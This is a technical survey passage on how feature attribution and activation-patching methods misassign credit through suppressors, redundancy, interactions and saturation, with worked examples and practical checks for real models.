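In the coin task, setting $x_2$ to 0 turns the output into $s + d$, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75% if the classifier guesses when the output is 0. Retraining without $x_2$, as ROAR does, doesn't recover the lost accuracy, because 75% is the best any model can do with $x_1$ alone. An attribution that gives $x_2$ zero credit therefore looks wrong with or without retraining. If the answer key lists only inputs associated with the target, a method can lose points on faithfulness for matching the key perfectly.

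### Does the model use the suppressor?

One can reply that the model does use $x_2$, so the score describes the function correctly. If the second sensor breaks and always reads 0, the noise returns and the model starts making mistakes. An engineer who saw a score of zero for that sensor would not expect those mistakes.

Haufe and colleagues question what "using a feature" means here. In the exact model, the output is statistically independent of $x_2$. If the noise changes, both sensors change together and the output stays the same. The output responds to $x_2$ only if $x_2$ is artificially changed alone, which creates rows that the data-generating process would never produce.

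In their medical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. A model may then use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. A high score for age could lead a doctor to treat age as a risk factor, or an auditor to suspect that the model penalises older patients, when the model is only removing the effect of age from the blood pressure reading.

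Whether a method should credit a suppressor again depends on whether it is meant to describe the model or the data. Doing so is an error only if the method is meant to identify inputs associated with the target.

A user can look for suppressors by checking whether each high-scoring input is associated with the target on its own. An input that isn't may be a suppressor or part of an interaction. In the simplest cases the pairwise difference distinguishes the two, since it is 0 for $x_1 - x_2$ and −2 for XOR. It won't distinguish them in a nonlinear model where the suppressor interacts with other inputs.

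### PatternLocal

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* extends the pattern method to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model with weights $w$ around the input to be explained, using LIME, KernelSHAP or a gradient. It then applies that linear model to the training data and measures how each input varies with the result:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \tilde{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{y}) + \lambda}, \qquad \tilde{y} = w^\top x$$

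The covariance and variance give more weight to training rows near the explained input. The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the scores stable when there are few such rows. PatternLocal uses the linear model's output $\tilde{y}$ instead of the true label because the scores are meant to explain the model.

The paper demonstrates this on an XOR of signs with a suppressor. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and the suppressor $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise, and the target is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ removes the noise and recovers the product. At $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, its gradient is (−1, 1, 2), so the suppressor gets twice as much credit as either $x_1$ or $x_2$. If the signals have variance 1 and every training row counts equally, PatternLocal gives (−½, ½, 0). The ordinary pattern method would give $x_1$ and $x_2$ no credit either, because neither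 covaries with the product.

However, the paper's proof that the suppressor scores zero uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and giving nearby rows more weight changes them. Suppose the signals and the noise are all Gaussian with variance 1, and a row's weight falls off with distance as a Gaussian with standard deviation $h$. The suppressor's score is then $2/(1+h^2)$ times the size of each decisive input's score. This ratio is one fifth at $h = 3$, and at $h = 1$ all three scores are equally large. As $h$ shrinks further, the ratio approaches two to one, the same as the gradient's. Making the explanation more specific to one input therefore also gives the suppressor more credit relative to the decisive inputs.

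On the XAI-TRIS images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the rule was an XOR and when a single shape could appear anywhere. The edge detectors did as well or better, however, when the movable shape was on a smoothed background. A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack the sharp edges that these filters detect. In the examples shown, PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's did.

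In these comparisons, the researchers tuned every method's settings on validation images to bring its maps close to the known answers, an advantage users with real data don't have because they have no known answers to tune against. PatternLocal also needs representative training data near the input being explained, and a given position should correspond to the same thing across images. Standardised medical scans come close to this, but ordinary photographs often don't.

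### An input that the prediction does not need

The second dispute concerns what "irrelevant" means for a single prediction. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a set of inputs sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any input would make it insufficient. They call an input irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

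One of their examples has four true-or-false inputs. The output is 1 when $x_4$ is true and exactly two of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true. At (1,1,1,1) the output is 0, because $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all true. Fixing those three inputs guarantees this output, and no other minimal set of inputs does. Flipping any one of the three changes the output to 1, while flipping $x_4$ changes nothing, so $x_4$ is irrelevant to this prediction.

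Yet $x_4$ has the largest Shapley value. Huang and Marques-Silva assume that the inputs are independent and equally likely to be true or false, so marginal and conditional replacement give the same result. The table shows how learning that $x_4$ is true changes the expected output.

| Other inputs already known | Expected output before | Expected output after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
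| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, $x_4$ is equally likely to come after none, one, two or three of the others, so its score is the average of the changes, 11/64 or 0.172. By completeness, the four scores add up to 0 − 3/16, so the other three inputs score −23/192 each, or −0.120. The gap is wider with a baseline of zeros, where $x_4$ scores 1/4 and the others score −1/12 each.

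A relevant input can also receive zero credit. In another of their examples, $x_3$ selects whether the output copies $x_1$ or $x_2$. At (1,1,1), $x_3$ belongs to a minimal sufficient set with $x_2$, but its Shapley value is zero. Learning $x_3$ lowers the expected output by ¼ when only $x_1$ is known and raises it by ¼ when only $x_2$ is known, and the two effects cancel.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that, for any number of inputs from four upwards, there are functions in which an irrelevant input has the largest score. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they checked two published decision trees to answer the objection that such functions are contrived. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of 768 possible patients. In a tree for judging whether fruit is ripe, this happened for 82 of 486 possible inputs. They counted every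 combination of feature values equally, so the share among real patients could be quite different.

These counts also leave out the signs of the scores, which affect how the scores should be read. For one patient whom the meningitis tree classified as ill, age combined with either home area or the absence of vomiting was enough to guarantee the diagnosis. The absence of petechiae, small spots caused by bleeding under the skin, was irrelevant but scored −0.143, while home area and vomiting scored 0.045 each. A doctor could reasonably read the negative score as evidence against the disease that the other features outweighed. Likewise, the positive score for $x_4$ means that learning its value made an output of 1 more likely on average, even though the output was 0.

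### Replies to the Boolean examples

Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that Shapley values and sufficient sets may measure different things. They reply that if a score gives zero to a crucial feature and the highest value to a feature with no role, they cannot see what it could mean that would not mislead people. They also cite an early justification of the method, according to which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

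The objection seems right in that the Shapley value does what its definition requires. The condition about zero contributions applies only to a feature that adds nothing to any set, and $x_4$ adds something to every set that lacks at least one of the other three. But the critics are right about how people use the scores. Someone who ranks features by absolute value to find out what would change this prediction will start with $x_4$, the one feature that can't change it alone and never needs to change. Single-feature removal with a baseline of zeros answers that question correctly here, giving −1 for each of the first three inputs and 0 for $x_4$, though it fails when either of two inputs is enough on its own.

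Another reply keeps the Shapley formula but changes $v(S)$, the value of each set of inputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) argues that the usual choice of $v(S)$ causes the problem, not the Shapley value itself, and *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* proposes a new definition that avoids all the known bad cases. A simple choice of this kind sets $v(S)$ to 1 if the inputs in $S$ guarantee the output and to 0 otherwise. In the four-input example, this gives ⅓ to each of the first three inputs and 0 to $x_4$. In the other example, it gives the selector 1/6 instead of 0.

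The main drawback is computation time. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant in this sense is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Computing any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features is at least as hard, because the score reveals which features are relevant. The simple choice of $v(S)$ can also be uninformative for large networks. If some extreme combination of the remaining inputs can always change the answer, only the full set guarantees the output, and every input gets the same score.

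### An input that raises every class score

An input can also earn credit because the tester explained the wrong output. Suppose a classifier computes these logits, or class scores, for classes A, B and C:

$$z_A = 2x_1 + 5x_2, \qquad z_B = x_1 + 5x_2, \qquad z_C = 5x_2$$

| Input | Class scores (A, B, C) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (7, 6, 5) | 0.665 |
| $x_1$ set to 0 | (5, 5, 5) | 0.333 |
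| $x_2$ set to 0 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 |

For the score of class A, with a baseline of (0,0), gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and single-feature removal all give (2, 5). The second input appears to matter more than twice as much as the first, but it can't change any probability. For the probability of A, the last three methods give (0.332, 0). The gradient of a probability shows why $x_2$ drops out:

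$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i} = p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The sum is the average slope across the classes, weighted by their probabilities. If an input raises every class score at the same rate, the average equals each class's slope, so the difference is zero.

Ordinary training can leave such a constant behind. For each training example, the derivatives of the usual classification loss with respect to the class scores sum to zero, so gradient descent on a linear classifier never changes the sum of an input's weights across the classes. If a noise input starts with random weights of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, training that removes its effect on the probabilities leaves it with a weight of 0.1 for every class. Its attribution for any class score is then nonzero and depends on the random starting point, even though the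 input doesn't affect the probabilities. A penalty on squared weights would shrink this leftover weight.

The attribution correctly describes the class score, so changing the attribution method won't help. The tester has to compute attributions for a different output. In the example, the attributions are (1, 0) for either $z_A - z_B$ or $z_A$ minus the average of the three class scores.

### Separating errors from answers to other questions

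A tester can tell these cases apart by changing only that input on the row in question, doing the same on other rows, and checking whether the input by itself is associated with the target.

| Input | Changes this output | Changes the output on other rows | Associated with the target | What credit means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise input the model ignores | No | No | No | An error |
| Copy the model ignores | No | No | Yes | Right about the data, wrong about the model |
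| Suppressor | Yes | Yes | No | Right about the model, wrong about the target |
| $x_4$ in the Boolean example | No | Yes | Yes | Right on average, wrong about what this prediction needs |
| Constant in every class, explaining a class score | Yes | Yes | No | Right about the class score, wrong about the probabilities |
| Constant in every class, explaining a probability | No | No | No | An error |

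Entropy-regularized Integrated Gradients gives credit to unused inputs, which is an error under this test. Sampling methods can make the same error by chance, though more samples should reduce it.

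## Attributing behaviour to parts of a network

Researchers also score the parts inside a network to find which ones produce a particular behaviour. In a language model, the parts may be neurons or attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The standard method, activation patching, applies single-feature removal to an internal part, so interactions and redundancy cause the same failures as they do with inputs.

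### Activation patching

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the method with verb agreement. A language model should continue "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". A researcher runs the model on "The managers" and records the activity of one attention head, then runs it on "The manager" with the recorded activity in place of the head's own. If the model's preference for "is" weakens, the head was helping to produce it. The score of part $i$ is

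$$\Delta_i = M\big(x \mid a_i \leftarrow a_i(x')\big) - M(x)$$

Here $M$ measures the behaviour, for example as the logit for "is" minus the logit for "are". The activity of part $i$ is $a_i$, and the arrow means overwriting it with its value on the other input, $x'$.

The replacement value matters as much here as the baseline does for inputs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons that seemed to matter when a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions had almost no effect either, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. The model depends on the signal from these neurons,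 but nothing suggests that the signal is specific to any particular capital.

### AND and OR gates in both directions

Patching works in two directions. A researcher can start with a clean run, in which the model gives the right answer, and corrupt one part by inserting its activity from a corrupted run on the other input. The researcher can also start with the corrupted run and restore one part by inserting its clean activity. In the table, each part outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and a later unit combines these outputs.

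| Combination | Clean run | One part corrupted | Corrupted run | One part restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: $\mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 + A_2 - 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR: $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A_1 - A_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum: $A_1 + A_2$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| At least two of three parts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As with removing single input features, corrupting one part at a time reveals both parts of an AND gate but misses both parts of an OR gate. Restoring one part at a time has no effect on the output of an AND gate, because the other part is still corrupted, but it fully restores the output of an OR gate. Both methods reveal the parts of a sum.

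Both directions fail in the last row. Removing one part from a clean run does not change the output, and restoring only one part in a corrupted run does not recover it. All three parts therefore score zero, although together they determine the output.

### Sufficient causes and backup causes

Mueller argues that researchers who patch one part at a time will systematically miss causes that are each sufficient for the same effect. In an example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would shatter it. A test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause, because the other rock still breaks the bottle. In a network, one neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both might make country names more likely. On text with both kinds of term, corrupting either neuron alone could change very little. More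 varied text would help to separate their effects.

A backup cause is slightly different, because it acts only when the main cause fails. Mueller cites backup heads in the language model GPT-2, and the Hydra effect, in which other components compensate for a missing head or layer. Suppose a main head adds 10 to the output, and a backup adds 7 only if the main head is removed. Removing the main head lowers the output by 3, removing the backup changes nothing, and removing both lowers the output by 10. Scores from removing one head at a time therefore understate the main head and miss the backup, whose effect is measurable only after the main head is removed. If the backup could supply the full 10, the main head would also score zero.

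Testing every combination of parts would reveal both kinds of cause, but the smallest GPT-2 model has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and far too many larger groups to test. Mueller recommends patching in both directions and building toy models with planted sufficient and backup causes for developing better methods.

The main objection is that effects in networks are usually additive. If every part adds a little to the output, removing any one makes a measurable difference. Mueller accepts that this is often true, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous sufficient causes in a large language model. But additive effects don't remove the problem entirely, because researchers usually keep only the parts whose effect exceeds some threshold. If 20 heads each supply a twentieth of the output and the threshold is a tenth of the output, they discard all 20. Some kinds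 of information may also be more redundant than others, in which case the omissions would bias the picture of how the network works.

### Separating the gates in a circuit

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for AND, OR and ADDER gates (their name for sums) in GPT-2 small. In one of their tasks, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then says that John gave someone a drink, and the model has to supply the right name, Mary. For each task they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections between parts that does most of the work. They searched once by corrupting connections and once by restoring them, then sorted the results:

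- connections found only by corrupting belong to AND gates;
- connections found only by restoring belong to OR gates;
- connections found both ways belong to ADDER gates.

The sorting mislabels some gates and misses others. If two parts feed an XOR and both change from 1 to 0 in the corrupted run, patching either one flips the output in both directions, so the XOR is mislabelled as an ADDER. Searches that score each connection separately miss a two-of-three gate. A search that discards connections as it goes drops the first of the three connections, because the output doesn't change, and keeps the other two. If it uses the same order in both directions, those two are also mislabelled as an ADDER.

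To check the sorting, Chen, Yang and colleagues removed one or two connections into the same part. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing one connection of an OR gate had little effect, but that was almost guaranteed, since a connection counted as OR only if corrupting it had seemed unimportant. The roles of the connected heads are better evidence, because the sorting didn't use them. OR gates almost always joined heads that earlier work had found to do the same job, as backups would. AND gates joined heads with different jobs that a later head needed together.

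The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER gates depended on the search method. A greedy search, which tries removing each connection in turn, found roughly equal numbers of all three. A method that estimates effects from gradients found far fewer OR connections, and a method that learns which connections to keep found few OR or AND connections. The counts therefore depend on the search method at least as much as on the network. Even the equal split is hard to interpret, because the researchers made the corrupting and restoring circuits about the same size, which by itself brings the AND and OR counts closer together. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output under every method, which supports the additivity objection.

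OR gates also explain why circuits are often incomplete. A circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate to perform the task. But to disable the task by removing the circuit, a researcher has to remove every connection of each OR gate and only one from each AND gate. The smallest sufficient set of inputs differs from the set of all informative inputs in the same way. A greedy search that corrupts connections drops the first OR connection it tries, because the output doesn't change, and keeps the last, because the output now depends on it, so which connection it keeps depends on the search order.

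Combining both directions reduced this arbitrariness. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found in both directions reduced performance on the task more than removing one found only by corrupting, though the two kinds performed about equally well on their own. The circuits found in both directions also varied less between random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, the average number of connections that differed between two runs fell by about 22 with the greedy search and 90 with the learned selection.

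### Evidence of sufficient causes since 2024

The most striking result comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They removed three connections from GPT-2 on the name task, singly and together:

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

This is the two-of-three pattern. Removing one connection from the intact model reveals nothing, and so does putting one back after removing all three.

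It is weaker evidence for separate sufficient causes. The three connections form a single chain, from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one attention head to the output, so they aren't alternative routes. An accuracy of 31% is also well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, so the damaged model usually scored the wrong one higher. Setting connections to zero may have disrupted the network instead of just removing information.

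Chen, Jin and colleagues also found two circuits of about 1,200 connections each that shared only 96. Each circuit got every name right with the rest of the network switched off. The researchers conclude that alternative mechanisms operate side by side in the normal model. However, accuracy fell to about 46% when one circuit was removed from the full model. If the two were redundant, the other should have kept working. The shared connections may be essential, or the remaining parts of the network may interfere. The search also rewarded circuits whose removal broke the task, so it was unlikely to return two fully independent ones.

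Yavuz tested every combination of 12 neurons in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Inserting the neurons' activity from a simpler question, such as who the main character is, changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, in this example from Scar to Simba. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never changed it. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two groups with no neurons in common could change the preferred answer alone.

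These groups are sufficient, but they mostly reflect additive effects and a threshold. Summing the neurons' individual effects predicted the groups' effects well, though a group's effect was typically only about 80% of the sum. If each of 12 neurons shifts the preference by 1 and a shift of 4 changes the answer, any four of them can change it, and each still has a visible individual effect. Consistent with this, non-overlapping groups were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was more sure (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. The study also selected neurons by their individual effects, so it would probably have missed purely redundant ones.

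*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a likely case of redundancy in a language model. Disabling a unit that distinguished function words from content words barely changed the predictions, but removing the same distinction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. Many units evidently carried the information, so scoring them as a group revealed an effect that individual scores had missed. However, the model had a specially designed logical layer, so ordinary models may be less redundant.

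Other studies disagree about how common alternative circuits are. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) reports several small sufficient circuits within Llama 3 models, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no strong, compact backup after the main circuit for recognising living things was removed from four models. The search for a backup used gradients, which can miss redundant parts. On balance, language models contain alternative sufficient groups of parts, but simultaneous causes that hide each other completely are much less well documented.

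### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run for every part. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activities in a single prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass:

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \big(a_i(x') - a_i(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a_i}$$

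The estimate is the slope in the clean run multiplied by the change that patching would make. Researchers can then actually patch the highest-scoring parts, which removes false alarms but doesn't recover parts that the estimate missed.

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which the estimate misses important parts. The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the weight on the first is $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. In the clean run $z$ is 6, so the weight is 0.998 and its slope is 0.0025. If patching changes $z$ to −2, the weight falls by 0.878, but the estimated fall is 8 × 0.0025, or 0.020. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all heads together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

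The second is cancellation. A part can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −9.9, which reduces the estimated total to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 10, which keeps the average away from zero. This takes one extra backward pass per layer.

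### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a patch. One might expect it to come from the curve of the patched neuron's own activation function. But the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

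$$\hat{\Delta}_i^{\text{corrected}} = \hat{\Delta}_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H_i\, \delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change in the part's activity, and $H_i$ contains the second derivatives of $M$ with respect to that activity. Computing the new term takes one additional backward pass and doesn't require calculating all of $H_i$.

The table gives the error in percent before and after the correction. The first error column shows the median over all attention heads. The other two show the average error over the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

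| Model | All heads | Top five, factual completion | Top five, name task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 4.1 → 1.1 | 68.7 → 65.6 | 22.3 → 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 → 0.5 | 41.6 → 35.8 | 14.8 → 5.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 → 0.8 | 51.7 → 43.2 | 16.5 → 9.1 |

The correction nearly eliminated the error for a typical head, but on factual completion it helped much less with the heads that matter most. On the name task it made Pythia-410M's estimates much worse, because the patch was too large for a single correction. Splitting the patch into five steps, with a correction at each, reduced the error to 18%, slightly lower than with no correction.

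In the saturated attention example, the corrected estimate of the fall is 0.098, still far below the true 0.878, because the curve is almost flat at the starting point. Using five steps gives an estimate of 0.920. The first estimate is recognisably unreliable because the correction is four times as large. Zhang and Wang use this ratio as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

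Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead patch a small sample of parts exactly and use the errors in that sample to correct the other estimates. This works because the errors follow a pattern. Many errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and in GPT-2 four components accounted for 80% of the total error. With the same amount of computation, the method reduced the error on single prompts by up to 26% compared with using all of it to check the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, its error was 75% to 79% lower than that of uncorrected attribution patching.

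Better estimates don't solve the problem of redundancy, because corrupting one part of an OR gate has no effect and even a perfect estimate would be zero. Gradients from the corrupted run find both parts, because the OR function has a slope of 1 there, but they miss the parts of an AND gate. Chen, Yang and colleagues added the estimates from the two runs together, and this improved completeness more for this gradient method than for either of the others. Each part of a two-of-three gate can still score zero in both runs, so finding all three requires patching them in pairs.

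## Reading attributions in a real model

Someone explaining a real model can't check the scores against a known rule, as a tester who planted one can. A feature with a score of zero may still matter, raising a feature with a high positive score may not raise the output, and two features with equal scores may play different roles.

### What zero, high and equal scores show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example of how people interpret attributions near zero. Ruishan Liu and colleagues studied whether dropping certain eligibility rules would change the results of cancer trials. They took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

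Raskutti and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients gives zero to any feature the function ignores, and that the Shapley value gives zero to any feature that adds nothing to any set. The converse doesn't hold, because a zero can also come from opposite effects that cancel, as happens for both inputs of an XOR at (1,1). For one version of the Shapley value, they found no general condition that rules out cancellation and no evidence of how often it happens in practice. A zero from refit removal is more conclusive, but it only justifies dropping one feature at a time.

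A high score means the method assigns the feature a large part of the difference between the output and its baseline value. The feature may still be a suppressor with no relation to the target, or one of two inputs that would each have been enough to produce the output. Equal scores are even less informative, since (½, ½) at (1,1) is consistent with an average, a capped sum and a product.

### The impossibility theorem

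Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attribution scores can be no better than guessing for some questions about how the output would change if one feature changed somewhat while the others stayed fixed. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would help, and an auditor may ask whether a diagnosis responds to a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. A method is linear here if it gives each feature of an additive model the score that feature would get if its term were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does the Shapley value with baseline or marginal replacement. Conditional replacement breaks linearity when features are correlated, as the scores for $3x_1 + x_2$ showed.

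Two other assumptions concern the setting. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range in question. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

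Now take any two ways the model might behave near the input, such as rising and falling, and any rule for telling them apart from the scores. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the rule's lowest probability of being right across all models that behave in one way, and sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right across all models that behave in the other. For a coin flip, the two add up to 1.

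Models with one feature show why. All scores in this table are for $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0.

| Model | Score | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $2x$ up to ½, then 1 | 1 | No change |
| $3x$ up to ½, then $2 - x$ | 1 | Output falls |
| $2x$ up to ½, then $2 - 2x$ | 0 | Output falls |

With a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, however the output varies in between. Linearity keeps the score the same if the model also has separate terms for other features. The score therefore can't show which way the output would move if the feature changed within that range.

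This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider averages over simple models, such as the family $ax^2 - x$ with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baselines are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the score at $x = 1$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The score and slope have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 1.5, which happens for 24% of the models.

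They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 examples per dataset, they tested whether each method could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but each feature was a single pixel, which rarely has much effect on a network's output.

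The scores still divide up the change from the baseline, which is all that their definitions promise. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model known to be simple, such as a linear one, and the gradient does answer questions about sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, a reader can change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, and the reader tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$. The probability of detecting a change in output of at least $\varepsilon$ is

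$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and there are no false alarms. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the change 92% of the time. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

### Six checks for a real model

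The following checks combine attributions with direct queries.

1. State the question. Decide whether it concerns the model or the data, one prediction or many, and which output. Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting five choices: what stands in for a missing feature, the baseline, the path, how the method alters inputs, and the rule for passing credit back through a network. They cite a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may come from methods that answer different questions, so it isn't by itself a sign of interaction, redundancy or saturation.

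2. Add noise inputs. A finished model has no place for new columns, so train a second model on the same data plus several shuffled copies of real columns. The highest noise score is a safer cutoff than zero. Schwenke and Atzmueller found that even random forests gave noise inputs fairly high importance on their smaller datasets. If a feature scores below the cutoff but shuffling it clearly hurts accuracy, its effects probably cancel, which points to an interaction.

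3. Remove suspected copies together. If removing either feature changes nothing but removing both changes the output, either one is enough. Refitting without one of them then separates two explanations. If accuracy holds, the data are redundant. If it falls, the features carry different information and the output was probably saturated. If removing one does as much damage as removing both, the features interact as in an AND.

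4. Test the feature alone and in context. Add it to a baseline input, then remove it from the real input, and compare the effects. Equal effects suggest that it acts independently of the others. A larger effect in context, or one with the opposite sign, shows an interaction. A smaller effect can mean redundancy, saturation or a condition that another feature fails to meet.

5. Vary the baseline. Change the baseline values of the other features only. In an additive model, this leaves the feature's Integrated Gradients score and Shapley value unchanged, so a shift shows an interaction or a shared cap. If a score drops to zero when the new baseline already produces the full output, the baseline is saturated.

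6. Compare retrained models. Use new random seeds and reorder the columns. If two features trade credit while their total stays about the same, they are probably redundant. Retraining reveals little about saturation, because every model may level off in the same place.

### OR and AND with identical scores

The fourth check leaves an ambiguity when a feature has less effect in context than alone. Sejong Oh proposes a way to resolve it in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* For each feature $i$, the test runs the model on four inputs: the real input $x$, a background row $z$ from the data, and the two mixtures that swap feature $i$ between them. Averaged over many background rows, the outputs give three effects:

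$$a = v(x_i, z_{-i}) - v(z), \qquad b = v(x) - v(z_i, x_{-i}), \qquad c = v(z_i, x_{-i}) - v(z)$$

Here $a$ is the effect of the feature alone, $b$ is its effect in context, and $c$ is the effect of all the other features without it. The difference $b - a$ measures how much the feature interacts with the rest.

Consider an OR at (1,1) and an AND at (1,0), where the background inputs are fair bits.

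| Quantity | OR at (1,1) | AND at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average background output | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Effect of $x_1$ alone, $a$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effect of $x_1$ in context, $b$ | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Pair score of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of $x_2$ without $x_1$, $c$ | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The Shapley value and the pair score of $x_1$ are the same in both cases, and only the last row distinguishes them. In the OR, $x_2$ already produces the output that $x_1$ would have produced, while in the AND, $x_2$ is false and prevents $x_1$ from having any effect. Changing the answer requires changing both inputs of the OR but only $x_2$ in the AND.

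Oh uses the three effects to label each feature. A feature is inactive if it has no relevant effect either way, standalone if $a$ and $b$ are about equal, amplified if the effect is larger in context, and reversed if its sign changes. If the effect is smaller in context, the feature is redundant when the remaining features reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and gated otherwise.

The test treats all the remaining features as one block, which helps with larger groups. Patching one part at a time fails on the two-of-three gate, but this test labels every input "redundant" when all inputs are true and the background bits are fair, because $a$ is 0.25, $b$ is 0 and $c$ is 0.5. It labels an XOR input "amplified" regardless of the number of inputs. The test doesn't identify the partner, so pair scores are still useful afterwards.

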